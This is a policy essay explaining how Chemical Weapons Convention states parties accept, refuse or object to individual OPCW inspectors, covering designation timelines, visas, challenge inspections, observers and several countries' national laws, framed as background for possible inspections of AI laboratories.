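# How states refuse individual chemical weapons inspectors, and what that implies for inspecting AI labs

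## What chemical weapons inspectors do and why their nationality matters

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty, in force since 29 April 1997, that bans chemical weapons and opens chemical plants and military sites in its member countries to international inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. Before an OPCW inspector can work in a country, that country's government learns her name and nationality and may refuse her without giving a reason. Governments that agreed to let foreign inspectors into their AI laboratories would have to decide whether they wanted the same right.

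### The treaty and its inspectorate

In the OPCW's official text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each state party (a country bound by the treaty) undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do so. It must also destroy any chemical weapons and weapons plants it already has. The U.S. government, in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, interprets the wording as banning use even in retaliation for a chemical attack or in a civil war.

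Inspectors visit ordinary factories because counting shells isn't enough to verify a ban that depends partly on what a chemical is for. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon, and so does any precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now commonly used to make plastics.

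All states parties sit in the OPCW's Conference, and 41 of them at a time sit on its Executive Council. The staff, including the inspectors, form the Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. The Conference appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Inspectors are full-time OPCW employees, not officials on loan from governments.

Each state party also has a National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW and accompanies its inspectors. Britain's is part of the energy ministry. In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security leads the escort at most private plants.

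### A routine inspection

Governments declare to the OPCW which plants make, process or use the chemicals that the treaty covers, and in what amounts. The Technical Secretariat then picks declared plants for routine inspections, which imply no suspicion. A state party that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection of any place in another state party, declared or not, and the host may get only 12 hours' notice. According to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms, no state party had yet requested one.

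How much warning a plant gets before an inspection depends on the chemicals it handles. The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how useful they are for weapons and how little civilian use they have. It also has a catch-all group for other plants that make organic chemicals in bulk and might be able to switch to more dangerous ones.

| Type of site | Inspectable when it handles | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
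|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (weapons agents such as sarin) | Any declared production | 24 hours before the team reaches the country | No fixed limit |
| Schedule 2 (limited commercial use) | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before it reaches the plant | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 (large commercial use, such as phosgene) | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before it reaches the plant | 24 hours |
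| Other organic chemical plants | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before it reaches the plant | 24 hours |

A team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples. Escorts accompany them almost constantly from the airport onward. India's National Authority for the CWC says in *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for escort officers, that every team enters and leaves through Delhi. In Britain, the escort is normally two National Authority officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. They open the inspection mandate (the Director-General's written instructions to the team) and check his signature. They also compare the inspectors' United Nations passports with the names on the notification and go through the equipment, which arrives under seal. Once the team arrives, the host country has 12 hours to get the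 inspectors to the plant.

At the plant, the company gives a briefing of up to three hours and usually a tour. The inspectors then walk through the production areas, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. They check whether the plant's activities match its declaration and whether anyone there is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists features that American firms should be ready to explain, including guard dogs, razor wire, decontamination gear, blast protection and the metals used in the process equipment. The Bureau accepts that most plants have legitimate reasons for these features.

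Much of the work is checking records. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors ask for a material balance covering the past three years and the current year to date, in which opening stock plus production should equal shipments plus closing stock. Suppose a plant began the year with 5 tonnes, made 40 and shipped 38. It should have 7 tonnes left. If inspectors find only 4, the company has to account for the other 3. Waste or residue in drums can explain small gaps. To test the totals, inspectors pick individual batch records and trace the numbers back to them. They may also interview employees, with a government representative in the room, and ask for samples, which the plant's own staff normally take.

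Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes up its preliminary findings, and its leader and a representative of the host sign them. A final report follows, and the host can attach comments to it. If the inspectors could not close the material balance because records were missing, or could not get into a building they needed to see, they may record an "uncertainty". The UK National Authority warns firms that such findings are rare and get a lot of attention, because they suggest to every other state party that the host may be breaking the treaty.

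Inspection reports are confidential, so other governments cannot read the ordinary report on a rival's chemical plant and depend heavily on the inspectors who wrote it. They still routinely receive declarations and general summaries of results, and the Director-General must tell the Executive Council if the findings point to a breach.

### International official, national citizen

While doing her job, an inspector may not take instructions from any government, including her own, and every state party has promised not to try to influence her. She must still be a citizen of a state party, and the treaty asks the OPCW's Director-General to recruit from as wide a geographical area as possible. Although her nationality is not supposed to affect how she works, the Technical Secretariat must disclose it to each government to which it proposes her, along with her name, rank and professional experience.

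Hosts care about an inspector's nationality because she may see a lot of sensitive information. The UK National Authority advises Schedule 2 plants to have process flow diagrams, operating procedures, sales invoices, import and export records and lists of products ready for the team. Together, these would be valuable to a competitor. Some of what is on site may interest a foreign army more than a foreign company. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises American firms in its *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* that government escorts will keep classified information and technology under arms-export controls away from inspectors. The OPCW recommends that certain plants show an aerial map and describe their fences, cameras and patrols in the opening briefing, and this information would be useful to a saboteur.

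Inspections are more sensitive at military sites. The treaty permits work with toxic agents for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and inspectors visit the facilities that produce Schedule 1 chemicals for this work. An inspector who learned which agents a defence laboratory made, and how much of each, could start to guess what the country's army expected to face.

Hosts can limit what inspectors see, a practice known as managed access. Escorts can cover equipment with sheets, log off computers, black out unrelated lines in documents and steer the route away from sensitive areas. They can also let the team choose one building or one filing cabinet at random instead of opening everything. In Singapore, government officials act as intermediaries between the inspectors and the company, according to Singapore Customs' *OPCW Inspection Process*. Documents normally stay on site, and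 British escorts check that the team has erased its hard drives before it leaves. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave the OPCW, and the treaty forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that.

### Spying, bias and hand-picked inspectors

These precautions control what the host shows an inspector, but they do little to limit how much she understands and even less to limit whom she talks to later. An engineer who once worked on a weapons programme could learn more from a glance at some pipework than a generalist would from an hour with the drawings. Her papers have the same protection as a diplomat's, and the team may send coded messages to headquarters. If she leaks, the Director-General can discipline her and, in serious cases, lift her immunity from prosecution, but only after the secret is out, and the treaty frees the OPCW itself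 from liability. A government that suspects an inspector of reporting to a hostile intelligence service will therefore want to keep her out, and it may have no evidence that it could show to anyone.

Besides spying, the host worries that an inspector could be unfair. The team chooses what to look at and which questions to press, and its members can have their own differing observations attached to the final report. On a team of two, one inspector determined to find a violation could have a lot of influence. Routine inspections leave limited room for bias because most of the findings are figures that the host can check and dispute on the spot. A challenge inspection would leave far more, because it begins with an accusation.

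The other states parties have the opposite fear, that a host will use refusals to pick its own inspectors. It could refuse citizens of its rivals, then individuals known for being thorough, until the only inspectors left came from countries that depend on its trade or goodwill. A cheating host would gain most from this, but an honest one would suffer, since few of its rivals would believe a clean report from inspectors it had chosen. Large-scale refusals could also leave the Technical Secretariat short of people to send at 48 hours' notice.

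A rival government would often be most reassured by a clean report from one of its own citizens, but that is the inspector the host least wants inside. Secrecy agreements and escorts ease the host's worry somewhat, and without them the case for a broad right of refusal would be even stronger. But they don't help other governments trust the inspection team. As a compromise, the treaty lets a state refuse individual inspectors, but not so many that the inspections stop working.

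### From The Hague to the plant gate

Suppose a chemical engineer comes from a country that has a long-running border dispute with a neighbour, and the neighbour has a large chemical industry. Both countries are parties to the treaty, so she is eligible to be an inspector, and the Director-General hires her. The treaty gives the neighbour no veto over her appointment.

The neighbour can first refuse her when the Technical Secretariat proposes her to the states parties for designation, the step that makes a named inspector eligible to inspect in a given country. It does this by replying in writing that it does not accept her, which is called non-acceptance. She can still inspect in countries whose governments have accepted her. Britain, for example, tells its companies that the government has accepted every inspector who visits them. If a plant or base belongs to one state party but is on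 another's territory, both governments have to accept her.

Even if the neighbour accepts her designation, she still needs a visa, and a consulate can keep her out by rejecting her application or never answering it, although she remains designated. If she gets the visa, she may work in the country for years without trouble until the border dispute flares up again. The neighbour can then lodge an objection, which is a written refusal of an inspector already designated there.

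If it does not, the Director-General later notifies the neighbour of an inspection, with her name on the team list. The treaty's drafters meant hosts to decide which inspectors to refuse before this point, and the neighbour can no longer ask the OPCW to take her off that team. Airport officials who check her passport against the list could still turn her back, but the government would then breach its duty to admit the team at once.

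A company can delay inspectors at the plant gate, but the treaty gives it no say over who is on the team. An American firm, for instance, may refuse consent, in which case the Bureau of Industry and Security seeks a warrant. Once the team is inside, the escorts may limit how many inspectors enter a particularly sensitive room, so some may have to wait outside.

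## How a state accepts or refuses an inspector under the treaty

The rules that decide whether the chemical engineer can work in the neighbouring country are in the first ten paragraphs, about two pages, of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. This annex, usually called the Verification Annex, binds governments as firmly as the treaty's main articles. Paragraphs 1 to 9 cover who may inspect, and paragraph 10 covers visas.

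### The list and the 30 days

The Technical Secretariat had 30 days after the treaty came into force to send every state party a list of the inspectors it proposed for designation, with a professional profile of each. The list also includes inspection assistants, such as the interpreters, medics and security staff who travel with a team, and a government can refuse them in the same way. Later additions to the list go through the same procedure under paragraph 8, so governments keep receiving new names as the staff turns over.

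The profile contains roughly what an employer would learn from a CV. A government that wants to know whether the engineer has a brother in a foreign intelligence service has to find out for itself. It must acknowledge the list immediately, and has 30 days from that acknowledgement to tell the Technical Secretariat in writing that it accepts each person. Anyone it has not refused by the deadline counts as designated.

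The treaty treats silence as acceptance, so a government that wants to refuse an inspector has to decide to do so and put it in writing. The treaty has 193 states parties, and some of them probably never look closely at the list of inspectors. If designation required a signed acceptance, a letter lost in a foreign ministry would be enough to keep inspectors out.

However, the 30 days start when the government acknowledges the list rather than when the list is delivered, and the treaty sets no deadline for acknowledging it beyond the word "immediately". By contrast, a government must acknowledge the Director-General's notice of an inspection within one hour. A government that never acknowledged a list would be in breach of the treaty, but on a literal reading its 30 days would never begin. The people on the list would then be neither accepted nor refused, and they could not inspect that country,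 because only designated inspectors may carry out inspections (paragraph 3).

To refuse the engineer, the neighbour has to declare its non-acceptance within the 30 days. Governments can decide for themselves what counts as a good reason, and the United States has listed some in a statute. Because they need not share their reasons, the Technical Secretariat can't distinguish a government that has evidence of spying from one that objects because it has heard she is thorough. It also can't correct mistakes, because it might never learn, for example, that the neighbour had confused her with somebody of the same name.

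The neighbour has to write only to the Technical Secretariat. None of the ten paragraphs requires anyone to tell the other states parties, or the engineer's own government, about the refusal. This probably helps explain why so little about refusals is public.

A refusal bars the engineer from verification work only on the neighbour's territory and "in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of the neighbour. The U.S. government takes such places to include ships and aircraft registered in a country, its military bases abroad and any territory it occupies. The engineer can still inspect elsewhere. She also seems free to help from her desk, for example by going through the neighbour's declarations before her colleagues fly out, because paragraph 2 restricts only what she does in places that the neighbour controls.

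Within those places, though, a refusal covers every site. Suppose the neighbour has fifty fertiliser and plastics plants and one defence laboratory, and worries only about what she might see in the laboratory. The treaty has no procedure for refusing her only at the laboratory, so the neighbour must either refuse her everywhere or accept her and rely on its escorts to limit what she sees in the laboratory. A cautious government may therefore refuse more people than it has specific worries about.

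### Why the day of the inspection is too late

Under paragraph 4, a state that has accepted an inspector may object to her "at any time". She remains designated until the objection takes effect, 30 days after the Technical Secretariat receives it, whereas non-acceptance takes effect at once.

Under paragraph 5, a state cannot object to an inspection team once the Director-General has notified the state of it. The U.S. government says this rule is meant to stop states from using refusals to delay or hinder inspections.

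The table below uses invented dates to apply these rules to the engineer and a Schedule 2 plant, which gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection. The border dispute is quiet when the neighbour receives her name, but flares up in early September.

| Date (2027) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The Technical Secretariat proposes her, and the neighbour acknowledges the list the same day |
| 3 February | Last day for the neighbour to refuse her by non-acceptance, and last day to issue her visa |
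| 4 February | The neighbour has sent no refusal, so she counts as designated |
| 14 September, 9 a.m. | The Director-General notifies the neighbour of an inspection, with her name on the team |
| 14 September, noon | The neighbour sends a written objection, which the Technical Secretariat receives at once |
| 16 September, 9 a.m. | The team reaches the plant |
| 20 September, 9 a.m. | The 96 hours allowed for the inspection run out |
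| 14 October | The objection takes effect |

The neighbour's objection cannot affect this inspection. It comes after the notification, so paragraph 5 forbids the neighbour to use it against this team, and even without paragraph 5 it would take effect 24 days after the inspectors had finished. It still applies to future inspections, so from 14 October the Director-General can no longer send her there.

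An earlier objection might not have helped either. If the Technical Secretariat had received one on 1 September, it would have taken effect on 1 October. She would still have been a designated inspector on 14 September, so the wording of the treaty would have allowed the Director-General to send her. He would probably have chosen someone else to avoid a quarrel, but the neighbour could not have required him to. To be certain of keeping her off the team, the neighbour needed its objection to arrive by 15 August, 30 days before a notification it could not have predicted.

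The treaty's rules for industry never require more than five days' notice, so for any routine inspection a government can't wait to see which inspectors are coming to which plant and then decide whether to accept them. It has to make standing decisions about people months or years ahead, without knowing what they will inspect.

A government with mild doubts about someone on a new list can refuse her immediately, and she will never visit. It can also accept her, watch how she behaves elsewhere and object later, but the objection has no effect for 30 days, and she could arrive with an inspection team before then. That risk is small for a country that expects few inspections. A country with many declared sites is more likely to receive her during those 30 days, so it has more reason to refuse her at the start.

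None of these paragraphs sets an expiry date for a refusal or requires a government to review it. A government that refused a young chemist in 2005 because of a crisis that ended in 2006 could leave the refusal in place for the rest of her career by doing nothing. By contrast, if a government doesn't respond when the Technical Secretariat first proposes an inspector, she is treated as accepted.

### How many refusals are too many

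The treaty sets no maximum number of refusals. The only limit is in paragraph 6, under which the number of inspectors a state has accepted "must be sufficient to allow for availability and rotation of appropriate numbers". This means having enough inspectors free at short notice and being able to send different people over time.

According to the U.S. government's analysis, the purpose is to stop a state from using refusals to interfere with its own inspections "without imposing specific numerical constraints". This is one government's reading and does not bind the others, but it fits the rest of the annex, which gives exact figures for much smaller matters. For instance, a challenge inspection's perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building. The drafters evidently could have set a minimum number of inspectors, but chose a word that each side can interpret.

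A state could probably refuse a large share of the inspectors before the number left became insufficient. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported on a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection. Their scenario gave the OPCW 200 inspectors. Suppose a state refused every citizen of ten rival countries, each with eight people among the 200. It would have refused 80 inspectors, and the remaining 120 could still fill twenty routine teams of six. The Technical Secretariat might find this insulting, but it would struggle to call the number insufficient.

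Suppose the state accepted only 20 inspectors. If half of them were on leave or inspecting elsewhere, ten would be free. Two teams of four could go out at once, but the same few people would keep returning, and there might be no munitions specialist among them. This state would be close to breaching paragraph 6 or already in breach. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about much of the range between 20 and 120.

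How much of the list a state can refuse also varies, because paragraph 6 is about the inspectors available to each state. A country with one declared plant needs far fewer inspectors than a country with several hundred, so it can probably refuse a much larger share. A challenge inspection requires many more inspectors than a routine visit. The workshop's scenario sent 30 to a single chemical complex, and a state that had accepted 40 might have enough for years of routine visits but too few for a challenge inspection, when a shortage would matter most.

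Paragraph 6 does not mention nationality, which leaves open whether a state may refuse every inspector from one country. There are two arguments that it may not. Under paragraph 2, governments respond on "each inspector", which suggests that they should consider people individually instead of refusing a whole nationality. Blanket refusals are also hard to reconcile with the Director-General's duty to recruit from as many parts of the world as possible, since there is less point in hiring people whom important states will never admit.

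The stronger case is that a state may refuse inspectors because of their nationality. Part X of the annex, on challenge inspections, expressly bars inspectors of certain nationalities, so the drafters wrote rules about nationality where they wanted them. They put no rule against refusing inspectors by nationality in Part II. They did require the Technical Secretariat to disclose each inspector's nationality, which seems to have little purpose unless governments might act on it. A ban on such refusals would also be nearly impossible to enforce while reasons are optional, because a government could refuse eight citizens of one country in eight separate letters without explanation.

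People who planned inspections seem to have taken country-wide refusals for granted. In the workshop's discussion of how the Technical Secretariat would put together a team, one expected constraint was that the inspected state "may have excluded inspectors from certain countries in advance". This shows what a group of experts in 2002 thought a state could do, but it is not evidence that any particular state had done it.

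Under paragraph 7, the Director-General must refer refusals to the Executive Council if, in his opinion, non-acceptance is preventing the designation of enough inspectors or "otherwise hampers" the work of the Technical Secretariat. The second ground is wider, and could cover a state that accepted 150 people but refused every inspector who could read its language or recognise its old munitions.

The duty to refer depends entirely on the Director-General's opinion, which he has no deadline to form. He may well prefer to talk privately with the ambassador, because he relies on the same government for access and cooperation, and the states parties decide whether he gets a second term. The paragraph also mentions only non-acceptance, so read literally, it doesn't cover a state that accepts everyone and then objects to them one by one. The U.S. government's analysis describes it more broadly,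 as a way to deal with abuse of the right to reject inspectors. On either reading, a state that objected to nearly everyone would breach paragraph 6.

Paragraph 7 gives the Council no special powers once it has the issue, but the Council can use Article XII, the treaty's general article on non-compliance. It can ask a state to fix a compliance problem and, if the state does not, recommend that the Conference restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges under the treaty. Other provisions allow the two sides to negotiate or, if both agree, to go to the International Court of Justice. None of these routes lets the Council designate an inspector over the state's refusal. In practice, the main pressure on the state would probably come from the Council's 41 member governments learning what it had been doing.

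### Bases abroad and visas

When one state party has a facility on another's territory, paragraph 9 requires both governments to consent to an inspector, which shrinks the pool of eligible inspectors. If the United States had refused 30 of 200 inspectors and Germany had refused 10 others, 160 could go to an American air base in Germany. Germany on its own would admit 190 and the United States 170.

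The U.S. government reports that the negotiators generally took "a facility of a State Party" in this rule to mean military bases and other government property. Germany is therefore responsible for giving inspectors access to a chemical plant on its territory that belongs to an American company, and an American refusal has no effect there.

If the base is in a country outside the treaty, such as Egypt, that country has no obligations to the OPCW and may refuse any inspector. The state that runs the base must take "all necessary measures" to persuade the host to accept the inspectors. If it fails, it must show that it tried, but the U.S. government does not consider the failure a breach of the treaty.

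Paragraph 10 requires each state to give the inspectors on the list multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within the same 30 days it has to consider the list. The wording is "each inspector", but the U.S. government reads it as covering only those whom the state accepts. On that reading, a government has to process a person's visa while it is deciding whether to accept her. If every state followed the rule, the engineer would hold a valid visa from the day of her designation, and no consulate would get to review her again when an inspection came up.

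In practice, consulates seem to get a second chance to review inspectors. According to Tucker, officials in The Hague might still have to apply for visas after receiving a request for a challenge inspection, which implies that some states were not issuing them in advance. Because visas expire and designation does not, each renewal gives a government a new opportunity to stall.

A government can keep an inspector out by withholding a visa instead of objecting. The treaty gives it the right to object, but refusing a visa to an accepted inspector breaches paragraph 10. A government willing to break that rule does not have to wait 30 days, can exclude an inspector who is already on a notified team, and can call the delay an administrative problem to avoid saying that it has refused anyone. Syria has used visa refusals in this way.

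A visa request can also reveal a surprise inspection in advance. If the Technical Secretariat had to ask the host state's embassy for 30 visas before announcing a challenge inspection, the embassy would know that something was about to happen.

### Challenge inspections

Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Director-General must draw up a separate list of people for challenge inspections, chosen from among the routine inspectors. The list must be long enough to allow for absences and rotation and must cover as wide a range of countries as possible. Governments accept or refuse the people on it by the procedure in Part II, so they again have 30 days and need not give reasons.

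As a result, a government can decide a second time about the same person. It could accept the engineer for routine visits to fertiliser plants and refuse her for challenge inspections. Part II doesn't allow partial acceptance, and this is the closest the treaty comes to it, though the government's choice depends on the type of inspection and not the sensitivity of the site.

Paragraph 2 of Part X then automatically bars citizens of the state that requested the inspection, and of the state to be inspected, from the team. Suppose the neighbour had accepted the engineer for challenge inspections during a friendly period, and her own country then accused it of hiding nerve agent. Without paragraph 2, the neighbour could not keep her out, because it would get only 12 hours' notice of the inspection and an objection takes 30 days to take effect.

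The ban covers only the accuser's own citizens. If the United States requested an inspection, a British or Canadian inspector could still be on the team, however closely their governments worked with Washington. A host that distrusted the accuser's allies would need to have refused their inspectors beforehand. Since it could not know who would accuse it, it would have to guess which alliances to worry about. According to Tucker, the accuser can recommend the kinds of expertise the team should have but can't name the inspectors it wants.

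Excluding the host's citizens protects the credibility of the result, because other governments might suspect a team member of going easy on her own country. But it can also exclude useful inspectors. The workshop's scenario includes an example, though it doesn't discuss the problem. One of its OPCW inspectors was an analytical chemist from the accused country who had not been back since its revolution. He would presumably have spoken the language and known how things worked there, and he would have had little reason to protect the regime, but paragraph 2 would have barred him from the team.

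Language barriers make inspectors' work harder. Tucker reports that during a mock challenge inspection in Brazil, some of the team spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard. The OPCW can't hire an outside interpreter just for an inspection at 12 hours' notice, because interpreters must also go through designation, which takes 30 days. The workshop suggested that contractors outside the country could translate faxed documents and audio files, since they would not need the host's acceptance.

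Routine inspections have no equivalent of the nationality ban in Part X. Nothing in the first nine paragraphs of Part II prevents the Director-General from sending a French inspector to a French plant. The contrast suggests that the drafters left this open on purpose, or at least did not think it important enough to forbid. A host would usually have less reason to fear that its own citizen was a spy, though it could refuse her like anyone else, and might well do so if she were a political exile. The treaty text does not show whether Directors-General have in fact sent inspectors to their home countries.

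The challenge rules have never been used in a real inspection. No state party had requested a challenge inspection when the workshop met in 2002, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay. There had still been no request by the time of the British guide of 2016. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial runs, but with teams of roughly ten people. It is not known how many names governments would strike from a challenge list if they expected a real inspection.

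### The accuser's observer

Citizens of the state that requests a challenge inspection may not join the team, but Article IX of the treaty, as published by the OPCW, lets that state send an observer. The observer can be its own citizen or someone from a third country, and the state must name them in its request. The observer travels to the same point of entry as the team and may stay in touch with the requesting state's embassy throughout.

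The inspected state may refuse the observer, but under different rules from those for inspectors. It can refuse after the request has arrived, even when the team is about to board its flight. It is supposed to accept the observer "as a rule", and if it refuses, the inspectors must record the refusal in their final report. The Director-General sends that report to every state party, so they all learn of the refusal, whereas a state can refuse an inspector quietly.

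The arrangement separates two roles that a rival's citizen might otherwise combine. An inspector would choose what to examine and help write the findings, while an observer watches the team work and can make recommendations, which the team is free to ignore. The observer openly represents the accusing government, so her presence is useful to that government, which would otherwise have to trust strangers.

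The host has good reason to be wary of an observer. According to Tucker, observers do not have the same obligation as inspectors to protect sensitive information, and part of their job is to pass on what they see. They have most of the inspectors' diplomatic protections, but not the one that shields samples and equipment from search. The U.S. government explains this as a precaution against observers carrying unauthorised samples or equipment in or out.

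A host can also admit the observer but keep them away from anything interesting. In a British mock inspection that Tucker describes, the organisers gave the person playing the observer a list of secrets to uncover. The host team responded by confining him to a small room for the whole inspection, and he called a press conference to accuse them of concealing essential information.

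## How governments decide whom to refuse

Few governments have published their grounds for refusing an inspector, but the U.S. Congress wrote three into law in October 1998, eighteen months after the treaty came into force (22 U.S.C. 6723).

### What happens to a name

The list with the engineer's name on it normally goes to the National Authority, which handles such lists as routine office work. Australia's National Authority is the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO). *Output 1.5*, a chapter of ASNO's annual report for 2021–22, records that ASNO answered OPCW notices adding people to the inspectorate, removing them or correcting their details.

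What a government does between receiving a name and replying mostly has to be inferred. A National Authority knows about chemicals and treaty paperwork, but it probably doesn't hold files on foreign intelligence officers. It would have to send the names to agencies that do, such as the security service, the police and the immigration department. The OPCW does not have to supply a date of birth or a passport number, so a common name could match dozens of records. The engineer's visa application would normally supply those details.

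Officials also have to read the proposed inspector's professional profile. If it shows that she spent eight years at a state fertiliser company, a security official might ask whether the company also supplied the army, and a trade official might ask whether it competes with a domestic firm. If the answers have not arrived by the thirtieth day, the government must either accept someone it knows little about or refuse her as a precaution.

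### The American grounds

In the United States, the decision formally belongs to the President. Under the U.S. Code, he must give "great weight" to his reasonable belief that any of the following is true:

- The person belongs or once belonged to a group that has carried out, attempted, plotted or assisted terrorism, or has taken part in such a group.
- The person has committed an act that would be a felony (a serious crime) under American law.
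- The person's presence on an inspection team would pose a risk to the national security or economic well-being of the United States.

The terrorism ground covers an inspector who once belonged to a terrorist group, even if she did nothing violent herself. The felony ground requires no conviction, and it can cover an act that was legal where she did it. Read literally, the felony ground might cover a chemist who once made nerve agent for her own country's army, although the OPCW needs people with that kind of experience.

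The economic part of the last ground can cover trade secrets. Suppose the engineer used to work for a foreign competitor of an American chemical company and expects to return there after the OPCW. Even if she never passed anything to an intelligence service, what she learned about the American company's process could be worth a lot to her old employer. The risk must be to the economic well-being of the country, and the loss of one company's trade secret might not meet that test, but the President decides whether it does.

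The statute's grounds for refusal concern the individual, and nationality alone is not one of them. However, the national security ground is broad enough for an official to argue that every citizen of a hostile country is a risk, because its government can put pressure on them, for example by threatening their relatives at home. The United States has refused Cubans and Iranians.

"Great weight" leaves the President free to accept an inspector despite one of these concerns, or to refuse an inspector for a reason that isn't listed. Congress seems to have expected refusals for unlisted reasons, because it barred every court from reviewing an objection, whether he makes it "pursuant to this section or otherwise". Only the executive branch can therefore check whether his belief was reasonable. The statute also doesn't name the agency that vets the inspectors, so it is unclear who supplies the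 information behind his belief.

As a second safeguard, Congress required a special agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to accompany inspectors whom the President accepts on each visit. It also barred employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulate pollution and workplace safety, from going along. Congress was apparently worried about spies, and it probably also wanted to reassure companies that a treaty inspection would not turn into a regulatory one.

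Requiring FBI agents to accompany inspectors costs money. In 1999 Congress told the National Authority to reimburse the FBI on request, up to $2 million over two years, and asked the FBI's director how he would pay for the work after that. In 2000 it exempted the plants where the United States was destroying its own chemical weapons. Inspectors monitored those plants for long periods, so FBI agents would have had to stay there as well.

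An FBI escort also makes it less risky to admit inspectors the government has only mild doubts about, because an agent can watch what they ask about. A country that can't spare counterintelligence officers for every visit may prefer to refuse such inspectors.

### Australia, India, Britain and China

Australian law contains no comparable list. Under section 100 of the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, once a minister is satisfied that the treaty's procedure has made someone an inspector for Australia, the minister must declare that person an inspector in writing. The minister has no discretion at that stage, so any refusal has to come earlier, in the reply to the OPCW. The section sets no test for that reply, so an Australian government could refuse the engineer without holding any particular belief about her. ASNO sends the replies, but it is unclear which agencies advise it.

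India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* gives the treaty the force of law and defines an inspector as someone whom the Technical Secretariat has designated under Part II of the Verification Annex. New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* and Uganda's *Toxic Chemicals Prohibition Control Act 2016* define the term in almost the same words. Such a definition brings the treaty's right to refuse inspectors into national law as it stands, without adding grounds for refusal.

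Section 4 of the Indian Act lets the central government deny a request to inspect a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection to be against national security or economic interests. The Act does not give these as reasons to refuse an individual inspector. The treaty obliges states parties to open those facilities, so India would probably breach it by denying such a request. India could refuse individual inspectors without breaching the treaty, as long as it accepted enough others.

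India's National Authority (NACWC) is an office of the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the central government as a whole. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), as reproduced on the legal website Tilak Marg, places it under the central government's control. The NACWC lists a chairperson and eight directors, including a senior official from the chemicals department and another from the Directorate of Revenue Intelligence, which investigates smuggling. The board therefore includes people who would care about trade secrets and people used to handling intelligence. It is not clear whether they see the names of proposed inspectors.

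The relevant part of Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* deals only with inspectors who are about to arrive. The Secretary of State, a government minister, may issue an authorisation for each inspection, which must name every member of the team. The company being inspected can ask the escorts for a copy. These sections set out no grounds for refusing an inspector, so the government can answer the OPCW as it chooses.

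British law also restricts court challenges. Nobody may challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over, so a company can't use a lawsuit to delay inspectors whom the government has accepted. This has nearly the opposite effect from the American rule, which protects the government's decision to keep an inspector out.

Britain's National Authority sits in the energy ministry, so another part of the government presumably vets inspectors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero told Parliament in its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) that Britain received five inspections in 2025. The report also gives yearly figures back to 1997, which total 227, but no figure for inspectors refused, so Members of Parliament can't tell from it whether the government turned any away.

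China had received 467 inspections by the end of 2016, more than twice as many as Britain had by the end of 2025. Of China's inspections, 107 concerned chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned there. A government that receives so many foreign teams must have some routine for checking who is on them, but it is unclear which agency runs it or whether China has any written grounds for refusing an inspector.

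These legal differences matter less than they seem to. The President can go beyond the American list, and no court can stop him. Any of the five governments could refuse the same engineer with the same one-line letter.

### What the OPCW means by clearance

A government that is unsure about the engineer may also consider how well the OPCW protects what she would learn. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex requires a written description of every job in the Technical Secretariat, including how much confidential information the holder may see. Staff may read a confidential document only if they need it for their work. Her secrecy agreement also binds her. At a plant, she may ask only for information her mandate requires, and she may not record unrelated things she happens to notice. Her performance reviews must consider how well she has protected secrets. If a state party alleges a leak, the Director-General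 must promptly investigate.

The annex also requires the OPCW to notify a country at least 30 days before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about that country's activities. For inspectors, "the notification of a proposed designation shall fulfil this requirement." When the OPCW sends the neighbour the engineer's name for designation, it therefore doesn't have to give separate notice that it plans to let her see confidential information about the neighbour's plants.

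The OPCW clears the engineer to see confidential information because her job requires it and she has promised to keep it secret. Governments usually vet people before granting a security clearance, which is formal permission to see classified information, and may ask about their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. The Confidentiality Annex requires no such investigation. Unlike a security clearance, the OPCW's clearance gives her no right to see classified material, either in the neighbour's laboratories or in her own country's. Apart perhaps from her own government, the governments that receive her name are the only ones likely to look into her background, so their right to refuse her is a large part of the protection against spies.

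This protection is incomplete, however. The annex entitles a state party to be notified of a clearance but not to veto it, so the neighbour can't stop an analyst in The Hague from reading the declarations for all its plants. The neighbour could complain, and the Director-General might quietly give the analyst other work. But the most detailed material tends to stay at the plant, because the annex requires the OPCW to remove as little confidential information as it can.

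### Should a government have to explain?

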